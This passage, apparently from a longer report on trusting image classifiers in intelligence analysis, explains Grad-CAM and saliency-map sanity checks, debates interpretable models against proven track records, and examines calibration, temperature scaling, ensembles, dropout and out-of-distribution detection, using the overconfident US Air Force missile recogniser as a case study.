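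Suppose that a network has labelled a vehicle "launcher". Grad-CAM takes the logit for that class, y, and calculates how much it would change if each number in each feature map rose slightly. This rate of change is the gradient, and software can compute all the gradients in a single backward pass through the later layers. Averaging the gradients over a feature map gives that map a weight:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

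Here Aₖ(i,j) is the response of filter k at row i and column j, and Z is the number of positions in the grid. A positive weight means that, on average, a stronger response from the filter would raise the logit for "launcher". Grad-CAM then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the maps together and replaces negative totals with zero:

L(i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖAₖ(i,j))

The software enlarges the resulting grid to the size of the image and displays it in colour.

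A simplified network might have only three filters, which respond to wheels, long shadows and trees and have weights for "launcher" of 0.5, 0.2 and −0.4. At one position the responses are 6, 5 and 1, so the total is 3 + 1 − 0.4 = 3.6 and the position appears bright. At another they are 0, 1 and 5, so the total is −1.8, which becomes zero. If the first position instead had no wheels or trees but a shadow response of 18, the total would still be 3.6. The analyst would see the same colour, because the heat map shows only the total and not which features produced it.

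The map therefore shows where the evidence was but not what it was. It also omits evidence against the label, because negative totals become zero. A network that relied on the contrast between vehicle and grass in MSTAR could produce a map centred on the vehicle, and an analyst might take that as proof that the network had recognised the vehicle's shape.

Even the location is approximate. For the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues describe, the grid has 14 rows and 14 columns, so an image 224 pixels wide gets one value for every 16 pixels. At half a metre per pixel, that is eight metres on the ground, or about the length of a tank. They also tested the method by drawing a box around the largest bright region and comparing it with the object's true position. Their network labelled 69.6 percent of the photographs correctly. Both the label and the box were correct for 43.5 percent of all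 the photographs, or about 62 percent of the correctly labelled ones. Some of the failures may be reasonable, because a network can recognise an animal from its head without outlining the body.

Selvaraju and colleagues acknowledge that a coarse map of a cat does not show why the network chose "tiger cat". To add detail, they multiplied the map by the output of Guided Backpropagation, an older method that picks out fine features such as stripes and pointed ears. Untrained people shown the combined maps could tell a stronger network from a weaker one, even when both gave the same labels. But the combined maps turned out to have a serious fault.

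### Maps that survive without the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that a map of what a network has learned should change if the network loses what it learned. They replaced the weights of trained networks with random values, starting at the output and working back one layer at a time, and drew a new map at each stage. They compared the new maps with the originals using statistical measures of similarity, and repeated the test on several networks and data sets.

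The maps from Guided Backpropagation did not change, even when every weight was random. The maps from the detailed version of Grad-CAM, which multiplies Grad-CAM's maps by those from Guided Backpropagation, did not change either. Plain Grad-CAM passed this test, as did the simplest method, which colours each pixel by its gradient. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear, though, because on one measure of structural similarity its maps stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

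Other methods fell in between. Integrated Gradients, for example, adds up gradients as a blank image changes into the full one. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised the network, the signs of the method's values changed so much that the rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once. Yet a person looking at the map could still make out the outline of the bird in the photograph, because the method multiplies the gradients by the image itself.

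In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. The networks memorised more than 95 percent of the meaningless labels but were no more accurate than chance on new images. Their Guided Backpropagation maps still highlighted plausible parts of the input. The researchers also ran an edge detector, which finds outlines without a trained model, and its output looked strikingly similar to some of the saliency maps. An analyst might find such a map convincing because it traces the outline of a vehicle, but it would also do so for an untrained network.

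*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's results depend on the images used. If a photograph contains only one object, both a trained and an untrained network may produce a map of that object's edges. The study therefore put a digit and a shape in the same image and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient method both passed this version by highlighting the object that determined the label, which makes Guided Backpropagation somewhat more credible. The two-object design also suggests a better test for radar images, where the vehicle and the grass could serve as the two objects.

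Neither study solves the deeper problem that nobody knows what the correct map looks like. A map that passes these tests depends on the network's weights, but it can still misrepresent how the network uses the image. Agencies that search satellite images would also need to test maps for object detectors, which find and label several objects in one scene. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) adapts the same two tests to these detectors.

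### Whether maps help people find errors

Adebayo and others tested explanation methods again in 2022, on a problem closer to the grass in MSTAR. They trained networks to rely on planted shortcuts, then examined whether the methods would reveal a shortcut to someone who did not already know about it. The methods were ineffective, especially for shortcuts that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some maps also suggested that a network relied on a shortcut when it did not. Heat maps are therefore of limited use for finding unknown shortcuts. Someone who already suspects the grass can check whether it is highlighted, but the masking experiments test more directly whether the network relies on it.

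In 2021, Giang Nguyen and colleagues asked 320 lay participants and 11 experts to decide whether a network's labels for photographs were right. Overall, heat maps helped them no more than similar images from the training set did. When the task was to tell dog breeds apart, which is hard for most people, teams of people and AI did worse with the maps than the AI did alone. The study also found that the automatic measures researchers use to rank saliency methods were poor predictors of how much a method would help people.

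Studies using HIVE, a 2022 framework for testing visual explanations, found similar results with nearly 1,000 participants. The explanations made people trust the network's predictions even when they were wrong, and did not help people enough to tell right predictions from wrong ones.

These results seem to contradict Turek's statement that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The difference may depend on what the user already knows. Anyone can reject the label "tank" if the map highlights a swimming pool, but when a map for a dog breed highlights the dog's head, only someone who knows the breed can tell whether the head supports the label. Untrained people looking at radar images lack the same kind of knowledge. An agency would have to test maps with its own analysts on its own images to find out whether they help.

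### Naming what the network found

When a heat map doesn't show what the evidence was, a natural remedy is to label the network's features. Several of DARPA's teams tried this. Gunning and Aha describe how Raytheon BBN matched individual units in a network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars, so the system could state that an object is a bicycle because it has both. At Oregon State, one network reduced another's decision to a few features, which experts then described.

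A description can still be wrong about what the network uses. A unit may respond to wheels in most images but also to other round objects, or it may respond strongly but have little influence on the label. A team at Charles River Analytics addressed the second possibility by looking for familiar concepts inside a network, systematically including or removing them, and building a causal model from the changes in the output. This method is similar to blacking out the grass, but it changes the network's internal values instead of the pixels.

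Matching single units to concepts often fails because many units respond to several unrelated things. A newer attempt to deal with this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the first network's internal values as a combination of features from a very long list. It is trained to reconstruct the original values from those features, under a penalty that keeps all but a few of them at zero for any one image. This makes a single feature more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing, such as "rotor blades" or "snow". People still have to look at the images that activate a feature and decide what to call it, and whatever the reconstruction misses stays unlabelled.

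An analyst could challenge a list of features more easily than a heat map. If the features listed for the label "launcher" were a long shadow and a dirt track, the analyst would see immediately that the reason was weak. Before relying on such a list, the agency should check that removing the named features changes the label, and that the names remain accurate on images from new places.

### Interpretable models or a proven record

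The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black-box models in high-stakes decisions and use models that are interpretable from the start. Her main argument is that an explanation matching the model in every case would be equivalent to the model, so nobody would need the original. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong about some inputs, and the user doesn't know which ones. An analyst who relies on one could be misled by errors in the explanation as well as errors in the model.

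Rudin also rejected the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. DARPA had illustrated this supposed trade-off with a graph that put deep networks at the accurate end and decision trees at the explainable end. Gunning and Aha call the graph notional, and Rudin labelled it fictional when she reproduced it. In her experience, the difference in accuracy often disappears when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a person's age and criminal record. Interpretable models are harder to build for images, but Rudin and colleagues had built a network that classifies birds by comparing parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs and adding up the similarities. The network reaches its answer through these comparisons, so there is no separate explanation that could be wrong. If such a network had learned to recognise BTR-70s by the grass in the background, the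 patches it matched could have shown grass.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an interpretable image model that shows how much each patch of an image influences the label. The model's maps changed greatly when the researchers randomised its weights, and they conclude that it really uses the highlighted regions. The randomisation test alone cannot establish this. HIVE is a more serious difficulty for Rudin's position, because it shows that an explanation can be faithful to a model's calculation and still fail to help its reader. It included interpretable models that compare image parts, and people still struggled to tell these models' right predictions from their wrong ones. Participants also disagreed with the models about which parts looked alike.

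The philosopher Alex London defended the opposite priority, also in 2019, using medicine as his example. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they were right to, because experience and trials showed that it worked. Theories about mechanisms have often led doctors to use treatments that failed or did harm. London concluded that where causal knowledge is incomplete, demanding an explanation can mean choosing a less accurate system because it offers a plausible story. He wanted regulators to limit each system to the tasks on which tests had shown it to be reliable. Joel Dudley, who helped develop the disease-prediction network Deep Patient, took a similar view in Scientific American. He noted that many drugs are also black boxes, and was less concerned about the network's opacity as long as clinical trials could show it to be safe.

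With one of Rudin's models, an analyst defending a label to the Secretary of Defense could point to the parts of the vehicle that matched confirmed images of launchers, and a specialist could dispute the match. An analyst following London might instead report that 92 percent of the model's "launcher" labels were right in a test with the same sensor and terrain. This second answer addresses the Secretary's question more directly because it concerns how often such labels are wrong. People judge a human source with a long record in the same way, and they cannot inspect that source's reasoning either, but they would still ask how the source got the information.

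London's argument is strongest for common objects that change little, such as trucks, because an agency can test a model on thousands of them. Medical trials work partly because diseases do not change in response to the results. But an army that learns what a classifier detects can change its camouflage, and the old test results then no longer apply. For rare events, there may be too few past cases for an adequate test. No agency has hundreds of examples of preparations for an attack on Alaska with which to measure a model's error rate. In that case, the analyst could use the model to choose which images to examine, and base the warning on what specialists can see in them and what other sources report.

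## The US Air Force missile recogniser that was confident and wrong

A model's test record applies only to conditions like those of the test. An experimental US Air Force program for recognising missiles did well under ideal conditions but badly on images from a different sensor. Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson, then the Air Force's assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described the experiment in December 2021. The program's high confidence in its wrong answers troubled him more than its low accuracy.

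### What Simpson described

According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first received oblique views from a sensor searching for one surface-to-surface missile, then data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He did not blame the algorithm, saying "We fed it the wrong training data". The developers had presumably trained it on the oblique views.

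The Air Force never published the model, the number of images or the way it measured confidence. Simpson did not say whether the program was a neural network, though in 2021 it probably was. Nor did he say whether "right" meant finding a missile, naming its type or both. His remark about confidence could mean at least three things:

- The average score was about 0.9, which is 65 points above the accuracy.
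- The score was above some threshold for 90 percent of the images. Since only 25 percent of the answers were right, at least 65 of every 100 images must then have had a wrong answer with a high score.
- The developers expected the program to be right 90 percent of the time because of earlier tests. In that case the remark is not about scores at all.

On the first two readings, the model was badly overconfident. An analyst who took a score of 0.9 as a probability would use the American scale's term "very likely" for the chance that the label was right, when "unlikely" would have been accurate.

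Later accounts have added errors. HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting* wrongly called the missile surface-to-air and gave the program a "90% confidence interval". Simpson did not use that term, which in statistics means a range of values. In 2026 Air Force Times wrote that the accuracy was 25 percent "in real conditions", but Defense One describes a test.

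The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody outside the Air Force can tell which change caused the recogniser to fail. The change in angle alone might have been enough. In Shaya's radar experiments, mean accuracy fell to 26 percent when the viewing angle differed by 45 degrees from anything in the training images.

Defense One quotes Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, who defines "brittle AI" as any algorithm that cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. She says that training data with too many images from one vantage point produces this brittleness. This explains the recogniser's 25 percent accuracy but not its 90 percent confidence, because a model could in principle give low scores to images unlike those it learned from. Two properties of neural networks help to explain why they often don't.

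### How training raises the scores

The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct class, so it can keep falling after the classifier picks the right label. For the tank with logits of 4, 1 and 0, doubling them cuts the penalty from 0.066 to 0.003.

Doubling the logits raises the penalty for a wrong label, from about 3.1 to 6.0 if the vehicle is really a truck. That increase cancels the benefit from nearly 50 correct labels, so doubling logits like these lowers the average penalty only if the network gets fewer than about 2 percent of the images wrong. A large network can get below that on its training images, so training keeps pushing the logits up. On new images the same network may be wrong 10 or 20 percent of the time, so its scores are too high.

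Guo, Pleiss and colleagues identified this mechanism in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer network on photographs of 100 kinds of object. The small network's average score closely matched its accuracy, while the large network was more accurate but had an average score well above its accuracy. Calibration also got worse when they made networks deeper or wider, or reduced weight decay, a training penalty that keeps the weights small. They do not claim to have proved that these changes cause overconfidence.

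Developers had little reason to notice the problem. Late in the training of one 110-layer network, its probabilities for test images got worse, as measured by a logarithmic penalty, while its error rate on those images fell from 29 to 27 percent, so a team that judged the network by accuracy alone would have kept training.

### Why scores can stay high on unfamiliar images

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, found a second cause in the structure of common networks. A ReLU network replaces negative intermediate values with zero. This divides the input space into finitely many regions, and within each one every logit is a linear function of the input.

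If you multiply all the numbers in an input by a larger and larger factor, the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves, where each logit changes at a constant rate. If there are two classes, and their logits grow by 2 and by 1 each time the factor increases by one, the gap between them equals the factor. The top score is 0.73 at a factor of 1 and 0.993 at a factor of 5, and it keeps approaching 1 as the input moves further from anything in the training data. Hein and colleagues proved that this happens for almost every starting input, as long as no two classes have identical rates in the outermost regions.

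Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because a pixel has a maximum brightness and the factor cannot grow forever. They therefore tested a network trained on ten classes of small photographs, such as cats and trucks. Its top score averaged 0.95 on new photographs of those classes, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the classes, and 0.83 on random noise. A score spread evenly over the ten classes would have been 0.10 for each.

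They then trained the network to give low scores to noise. The average score fell to 0.10 on noise and 0.26 on house numbers, but stayed at 0.76 on photographs of other everyday objects and animals, which look more like the training images. A missile seen from above probably has more in common with this last group, because it would still be a long, thin object on a vehicle or launch pad and could produce many of the features the network had learned from oblique views.

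### Are newer networks better?

For a few years it seemed that better designs might solve the problem. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) tested 180 image models and found that some recent ones were both more accurate and better calibrated than those Guo and colleagues had studied. The best included vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Their calibration also worsened more slowly as the researchers blurred or otherwise degraded the images.

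*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that still newer networks were underconfident on familiar photographs. Degrading the photographs seemed to improve calibration, because accuracy fell faster than the confidence scores did, which cancelled some of the underconfidence. But when Hekler and colleagues retrained such networks on pictures of skin lesions and degraded those, calibration got worse as errors increased, just as it had in older networks. They suspect that the good results on ordinary photographs came from pretraining on huge numbers of similar pictures.

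The results for satellite and aerial images are less encouraging. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) added a simple classifier on top of each of 16 pretrained networks and tested them under simulated conditions such as cloud. All of them performed worse as conditions deteriorated. Under the heaviest cloud, average accuracy fell to 15 percent, and the models were still overconfident.

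Cloud made networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images more overconfident than those pretrained on ordinary photographs, although the two groups were equally well calibrated on clear images. Lehmann and colleagues also found that cloud changed the internal features of the satellite and aerial group less, even though these features lost just as much of the information needed for the task. The classifier that used these features therefore received values that resembled those from clear images but contained little useful information.

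Few buyers would have learned this from the developers. Lehmann and colleagues checked 152 papers on models for satellite and aerial images, and none reported a measure of calibration.

### Expected calibration error

The most common such measure is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, engineers need a set of test images with known answers. They sort the model's detections into groups, or bins, with similar scores, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of labels that were right:

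ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/n) × |accuracyₘ − scoreₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of detections in bin m, n is the total number of detections, and the vertical bars mean that the sign of the gap is ignored. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero. The table shows the calculation for an invented test with 1,000 detections.

| Detections | Average score | Number right | Accuracy | Gap | Share of detections × gap |
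|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.95 | 480 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.090 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 180 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.045 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| **1,000** | | **710** | | | **ECE = 0.14** |

On average, the scores in this test differ from the true accuracy by 14 percentage points, an ECE of 0.14. That would be poor but not extraordinary, since most of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested had an ECE between 0.04 and 0.10, and the worst reached 0.17. If Simpson meant that the missile recogniser's average score was 0.9, its ECE was at least 0.65.

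ECE depends partly on how engineers choose the bins. If each bin held only ten detections, a perfectly calibrated model with scores of 0.9 would still show an average gap of about 0.07 between confidence and accuracy by chance. Minderer and colleagues found that changing the number of bins could reverse the apparent relationship between accuracy and calibration, so an ECE figure from a small test needs careful interpretation.

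### How a good average hides a bad class

A more serious weakness for intelligence work is that common objects dominate the average. Suppose a model makes 1,000 detections, all with a score of 0.9. It labels 980 objects "truck", 890 of them correctly, and the other 20 "launcher", only 5 of them correctly. With 895 correct labels, its accuracy is 0.895 and its ECE is 0.005. By this measure the model is almost perfect, yet its "launcher" labels have the same gap as Simpson's missile recogniser, with a score of 0.9 and an accuracy of 25 percent.

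Sorting the detections by class before averaging does not help much, because the gap of 0.65 for launchers gets only 2 percent of the weight. The ECE rises only to about 0.02, so the buyer has to ask for the launcher figure separately.

The same problem affects unfamiliar images, which are usually rare or absent in a test set. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods of estimating uncertainty on artificial data with two classes. All six were reasonably well calibrated on the test data, but none of the four that used neural networks consistently showed more uncertainty for inputs far from the training data. The study covers only three simple data sets, but it shows that a model can have a good ECE and still be overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. The missile recogniser could likewise have had an excellent ECE on oblique views.

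### Temperature scaling

Engineers can often correct overconfidence on familiar images without retraining the network. In temperature scaling, they divide every logit by the same positive number, the temperature T, before applying softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / [exp(z₁/T) + exp(z₂/T) + … + exp(zₙ/T)]

With a temperature of 2, the tank's logits of 4, 1 and 0 become 2, 0.5 and 0. The score for "tank" falls from 0.94 to 0.74, while "truck" rises from 0.05 to 0.16 and "launcher" from 0.02 to 0.10. A temperature below 1 raises the top score. Neither changes which label scores highest, so accuracy stays the same.

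Engineers find the right temperature by taking labelled images kept out of training and choosing the value of T that gives the lowest logarithmic penalty on them. The network's weights do not change, and the calculation takes less than a second. For the 110-layer network with the high scores, Guo and colleagues reduced the ECE from 0.165 to 0.013 this way. Temperature scaling did better on images than several more complicated methods, which suggests that these networks were overconfident by a similar factor across the range of scores.

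### Why a temperature could not have repaired the missile recogniser

Guo and colleagues say this works only if the images used to choose the temperature come from the same distribution as the images the model will classify. The near-vertical views came from a different distribution.

Suppose the recogniser had ten classes and always gave equal scores to the nine it did not choose. On oblique views the developers had kept out of training, its top score was 0.97 and it was right 92 percent of the time. A temperature of about 1.2 would lower the score to 0.92, matching the accuracy. On near-vertical views, where the top score was 0.90, the same temperature would lower it only to 0.80. The model was right 25 percent of the time on those views, so most of the gap between score and accuracy would remain.

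A temperature of 4 would lower the near-vertical score to 0.25. But the developers could have found that value only with labelled near-vertical images, which they could also have used to retrain the model. The same temperature would lower the score on oblique views to 0.31, although 92 percent of the labels on those views were right. Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every image, whether or not the model was trained on similar views.

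With fewer classes, even the right images might not have been enough. The highest of n scores cannot be lower than 1/n, because the scores add up to 1. If the recogniser only had to choose between "missile" and "no missile", its top score could not fall below 0.5 at any temperature.

Experiments with real shifts support this. Lehmann and colleagues found that temperatures chosen on clear satellite and aerial images could not counteract the overconfidence under cloud and other simulated conditions. Hekler and colleagues found that temperature scaling increased the ECE of one of the newer networks they tested by 0.034 on the most degraded photographs.

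The correction can also make a classifier more confident in its errors. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) describes two networks whose scores were too low on one collection of chest X-rays, so the best temperatures were below 1, between about 0.75 and 0.82, and raised the confident scores. When the researchers applied these temperatures to a second collection, the effect on ECE was mixed, but confidence in wrong answers consistently increased. A newer missile recogniser might be underconfident on the views its developers had, and a temperature chosen on those views would then make its errors on other views look more certain.

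Ensembles, dropout and detectors of unfamiliar inputs are meant to flag individual images that the model may misclassify. A simpler check was possible here because the Air Force knew which sensor had taken each image and at roughly what angle. The software could have withheld scores for near-vertical views until someone had tested the model on them.

A small test of this kind can reveal a failure this large. If the model had labelled 20 near-vertical images of different missiles and been right about 5, a standard 95 percent interval would put its accuracy between about 11 and 47 percent, far below 90 percent. But even 20 such images may be hard to get. Defense One reports that pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are much harder to collect than pictures of pedestrians, and that researchers increasingly use artificial images instead. These can add missing angles to the training data, but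 testing on them doesn't establish how the model will perform on real images.

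## Testing uncertainty methods on unfamiliar images

Temperature scaling corrects every score in the same way, so it cannot warn an analyst about one particular image. To get such a warning, engineers can run several networks on the image and compare their outputs, run one network repeatedly with different parts switched off, or measure how much the image differs from the training data. In 2019, researchers at Google compared several methods on increasingly corrupted photographs, and groups of networks gave the most trustworthy scores. Later tests on satellite and radar images have been less encouraging.

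### Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A deep ensemble is a group of networks with the same design and the same training images. Each network starts from different random weights, so training leads it to a different solution. When a new image arrives, the software runs it through every network, applies softmax to each set of logits and averages the scores:

p̄(i) = (1/M) Σₘ pₘ(i)

Here pₘ(i) is the score that network m gives to class i, and M is the number of networks. Suppose five networks give a vehicle scores of 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.35 and 0.11 for the class "launcher". The average is 0.60, but an analyst who had only the first network would see 0.99. Five networks take five times as much computation to train and run as one, and five times as much storage.

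Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout sets a random selection of the network's intermediate values to zero at each training step, so that the network can't depend too much on any of them. Engineers normally switch it off after training, but in 2016 Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed leaving it on. The software runs the same image through the network many times, zeroing a different random selection each time. It averages the results to get a score and uses their spread as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

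This method needs no extra storage, but 30 passes take about 30 times as much computation as one. In experiments on medical images, *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) found little benefit beyond 20 to 30 passes. It also found that dropout tends to mark large areas of an image as slightly uncertain instead of locating the errors.

### The 2019 benchmark

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) used two standard collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, with small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, with 1,000 classes. They corrupted the test photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring them, each at five levels of severity. The correct labels stayed the same, so the researchers could measure accuracy and calibration as the images got worse. Ideally, a model's confidence scores would fall as fast as its accuracy.

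The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE) of four methods on the corrupted images. The upper-quartile column shows how each method did in harder conditions, since a quarter of the corrupted versions had an error above that value.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
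| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Dropout and the ensemble did about equally well in typical conditions, but the ensemble was clearly better in harder ones. The ensemble's upper quartile on ImageNet was about a third of the single network's. All the methods became less reliable as the corruption increased, and good calibration on clean images did not usually carry over to corrupted ones.

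Dropout looks worse on a second measure, the Brier score, which is based on the squared gap between each confidence score and the correct answer. Lower values are better, and the value falls when confidence scores separate right labels from wrong ones as well as when they match the average accuracy. On ImageNet the median was 0.667 for the ensemble, 0.733 for the single network and 0.754 for dropout. Dropout therefore improved calibration without making the confidence scores better overall.

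An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, so Ovadia and colleagues tested whether size explained its advantage. They doubled the number of filters in single networks, but the larger networks were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or heavy corruption. Most of an ensemble's benefit came from its first five networks, although adding more, up to 50, still helped.

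Ensembles were not the best method on every dataset. On handwritten digits, stochastic variational inference did best. It learns a range of plausible values for each weight instead of a single value, but the researchers found it hard to get working on larger problems. On data about online ad clicks, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.100, slightly higher than a single network's 0.097.

One of the tests resembles the missile recogniser's problem. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to identify ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on a mixture that included 60 classes they had never seen. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65 percent of the labels to which they gave scores of 0.9 or more were right.

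### From corrupted photographs to satellite images

Artificial corruption is a convenient test because researchers can control its severity and already know the correct labels. But the results may not predict how well a method will work on images from a new place or sensor. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found that techniques which made networks more robust to artificial changes brought little or no consistent improvement on real ones. Only larger training sets helped broadly, and the gains were small.

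Similar tests now exist for aerial images. *REOBench* (2025) applies 12 kinds of disturbance to high-resolution aerial and satellite photographs, but does not cover radar. *RSPDBench* (2026) points out that the severity levels in *REOBench* do not match the specifications of real sensors. An agency therefore cannot use such a test to tell how a known fault in its own satellite would affect a model's performance.

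Some newer studies test whether uncertainty estimates find a model's mistakes, which matters more to an analyst than average calibration. In *Uncertainty evaluation of segmentation models for Earth observation*, Rey, Mnih and colleagues (2025) trained models to label every pixel of satellite images by crop or type of land cover. They used two collections, one of French farmland and one of about 200,000 samples from around the world. Ensembles of five networks produced better maps than single networks. On the French images, the average overlap between predicted and true areas rose from 64.8 to 66.2 percent for the best type of network. But the ensembles' uncertainty estimates were no better than those of single networks at finding wrongly labelled pixels.

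Disagreement between ensemble members, which should be the ensemble's special advantage, was worse at finding errors than the highest averaged score. The type of network mattered more than the uncertainty method, and a vision transformer clearly outperformed two convolutional designs on the French images. Uncertainty was more useful for whole images than for single pixels. An agency could therefore use it to decide which images to send to an analyst, but should not expect it to show exactly where the errors are.

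Lehmann and colleagues reached a more negative conclusion. In their tests of simulated cloud and other conditions, deep ensembles could not make up for the loss of calibration. They also tried a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty can grow as images differ more from the training examples. It roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images.

The difference from the 2019 results probably has to do with what the ensemble members shared. Ovadia and colleagues trained every network in full, whereas Lehmann and colleagues trained only the simple classifiers on top of their pretrained networks, as is usual. The members of an ensemble built this way all receive the same features, so if cloud removes the information that distinguishes a launcher from a truck, every member loses it. A buyer who hears that a product uses an ensemble should therefore ask how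 much of the network its members share.

### A test on landmines and unexploded ordnance

*Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues, 2025) is a small defence example of Monte Carlo dropout. The researchers adapted a network pretrained on ImageNet to distinguish landmines, grenades, projectiles and rockets (UXO means unexploded ordnance). They used 5,208 images for training, 496 for validation and 248 for testing. To classify an image, they ran it through the network 100 times, each time randomly switching off a tenth of the values just before the last layer.

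The network labelled all 248 test images correctly. The researchers then altered a picture of a grenade with adversarial attacks, which are changes calculated to mislead a network but too small for a person to notice. The network's uncertainty about the original image, measured by the variance across the 100 runs, was 0.222. One type of attack made the network label the grenade a landmine and raised the uncertainty to 2.454, or to 5.614 when the changes were larger. Another type made the network label it a projectile but raised the uncertainty only to between 0.278 and 0.555.

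Choosing a threshold from these figures would be hard. The network labelled one noisy training image correctly but with an uncertainty of 0.839, so any threshold low enough to catch the second attack would also have flagged that image. The figures are also too large to be variances of scores between 0 and 1, so they presumably describe the logits. Logits have no fixed scale, so an uncertainty of 0.5 may mean something different in another network.

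The images are a more basic limitation. Militaries rarely publish pictures of landmines, so Lekhak and colleagues used a public collection of simulated ones. Their results for attacks come from a single example, and they describe the work as a proof of concept that needs testing on real images. They also applied dropout only immediately before the last layer. Ovadia and colleagues had found that this version, which takes less computation, gave less uncertain predictions on unfamiliar data than dropout throughout the network. Its median ECE on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 0.136, slightly worse than that of a single network without dropout.

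### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs leaves the label alone and estimates how unusual the image is. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. One common version compares the features of the new image with those of its nearest neighbours:

1. Run a set of reference images, similar to the training images, through the network and save the values from the layer before the last.
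2. Measure the distance from each reference image to its nearest neighbour, and choose a limit that only 1 percent of them exceed.
3. Run the new image through the network, measure the distance to the nearest reference image and flag the new image if the distance is over the limit.

This needs only one network and one pass per image, plus storage for the saved values and time to search them.

Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025), in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*, tested such a detector on radar images for the US Navy and Air Force. They trained networks on simulated images of ten MSTAR vehicles, adding heavy random noise because it helped the networks recognise vehicles in real images. The table gives the share of images that the detector flagged, as a range across four networks.

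| Test images | Share flagged | Accuracy of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with added noise (as in training) | 1–2% | high |
| Simulated, without added noise | 48–92% | high |
| Real, at similar radar angles | 16–32% | lower than on simulated images |
| Real, at a much steeper angle | 82–96% | lower |
| Photographs of everyday objects | 100% | not applicable |

The detector flagged images that had nothing to do with vehicles, but its flags were a poor guide to errors. It flagged more of the simulated images without added noise than of the real images at similar angles, although the networks labelled the simulated images more accurately. At the steep angle, the network with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. Rainey and colleagues conclude that such a detector cannot replace a measure of performance, since a network can label flagged images correctly and mislabel unflagged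 ones. An analyst who checked only the flagged images would spend time confirming correct labels and miss the errors in the rest.

Detection becomes harder when the new images resemble the old ones. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained a network on one collection of aerial photographs and tested it on another with the same types of scene. Accuracy fell from 98.2 to 84.4 percent. They then tried six detectors, which took 0.15 to 3.7 milliseconds per image. Given a random image from each collection, the detectors rated the unfamiliar one as more unusual 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

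The detectors were too inaccurate to provide a useful alarm. When set to correctly identify 95 percent of the images from one collection, they misidentified 83 to 88 percent of the images from the other. Using the network's highest score as the detector gave 72 percent on the random-pair test, and the more elaborate methods added at most five percentage points.

Groups of images are easier to judge than single images. Almansour and Tonguz also used statistical tests that compare 16, 32 or 64 new images with a reference set, and these tests generally became more reliable as the group grew. Such a test might have detected that the missile recogniser was receiving images from a new sensor. It would not have identified the wrong labels, and a drone would have to collect a group of images before it could raise an alarm.

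An agency with many unlabelled images from a new region can also use them to train a detector for unfamiliar images. Ekim, Tadesse and Robinson (2024) did this with satellite images in *Distribution Shifts at Scale*. They used the network's internal values to sort the new images into familiar and unfamiliar, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups. In 17 experiments, their method performed about as well as the best existing detectors.

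### Splitting the uncertainty in two

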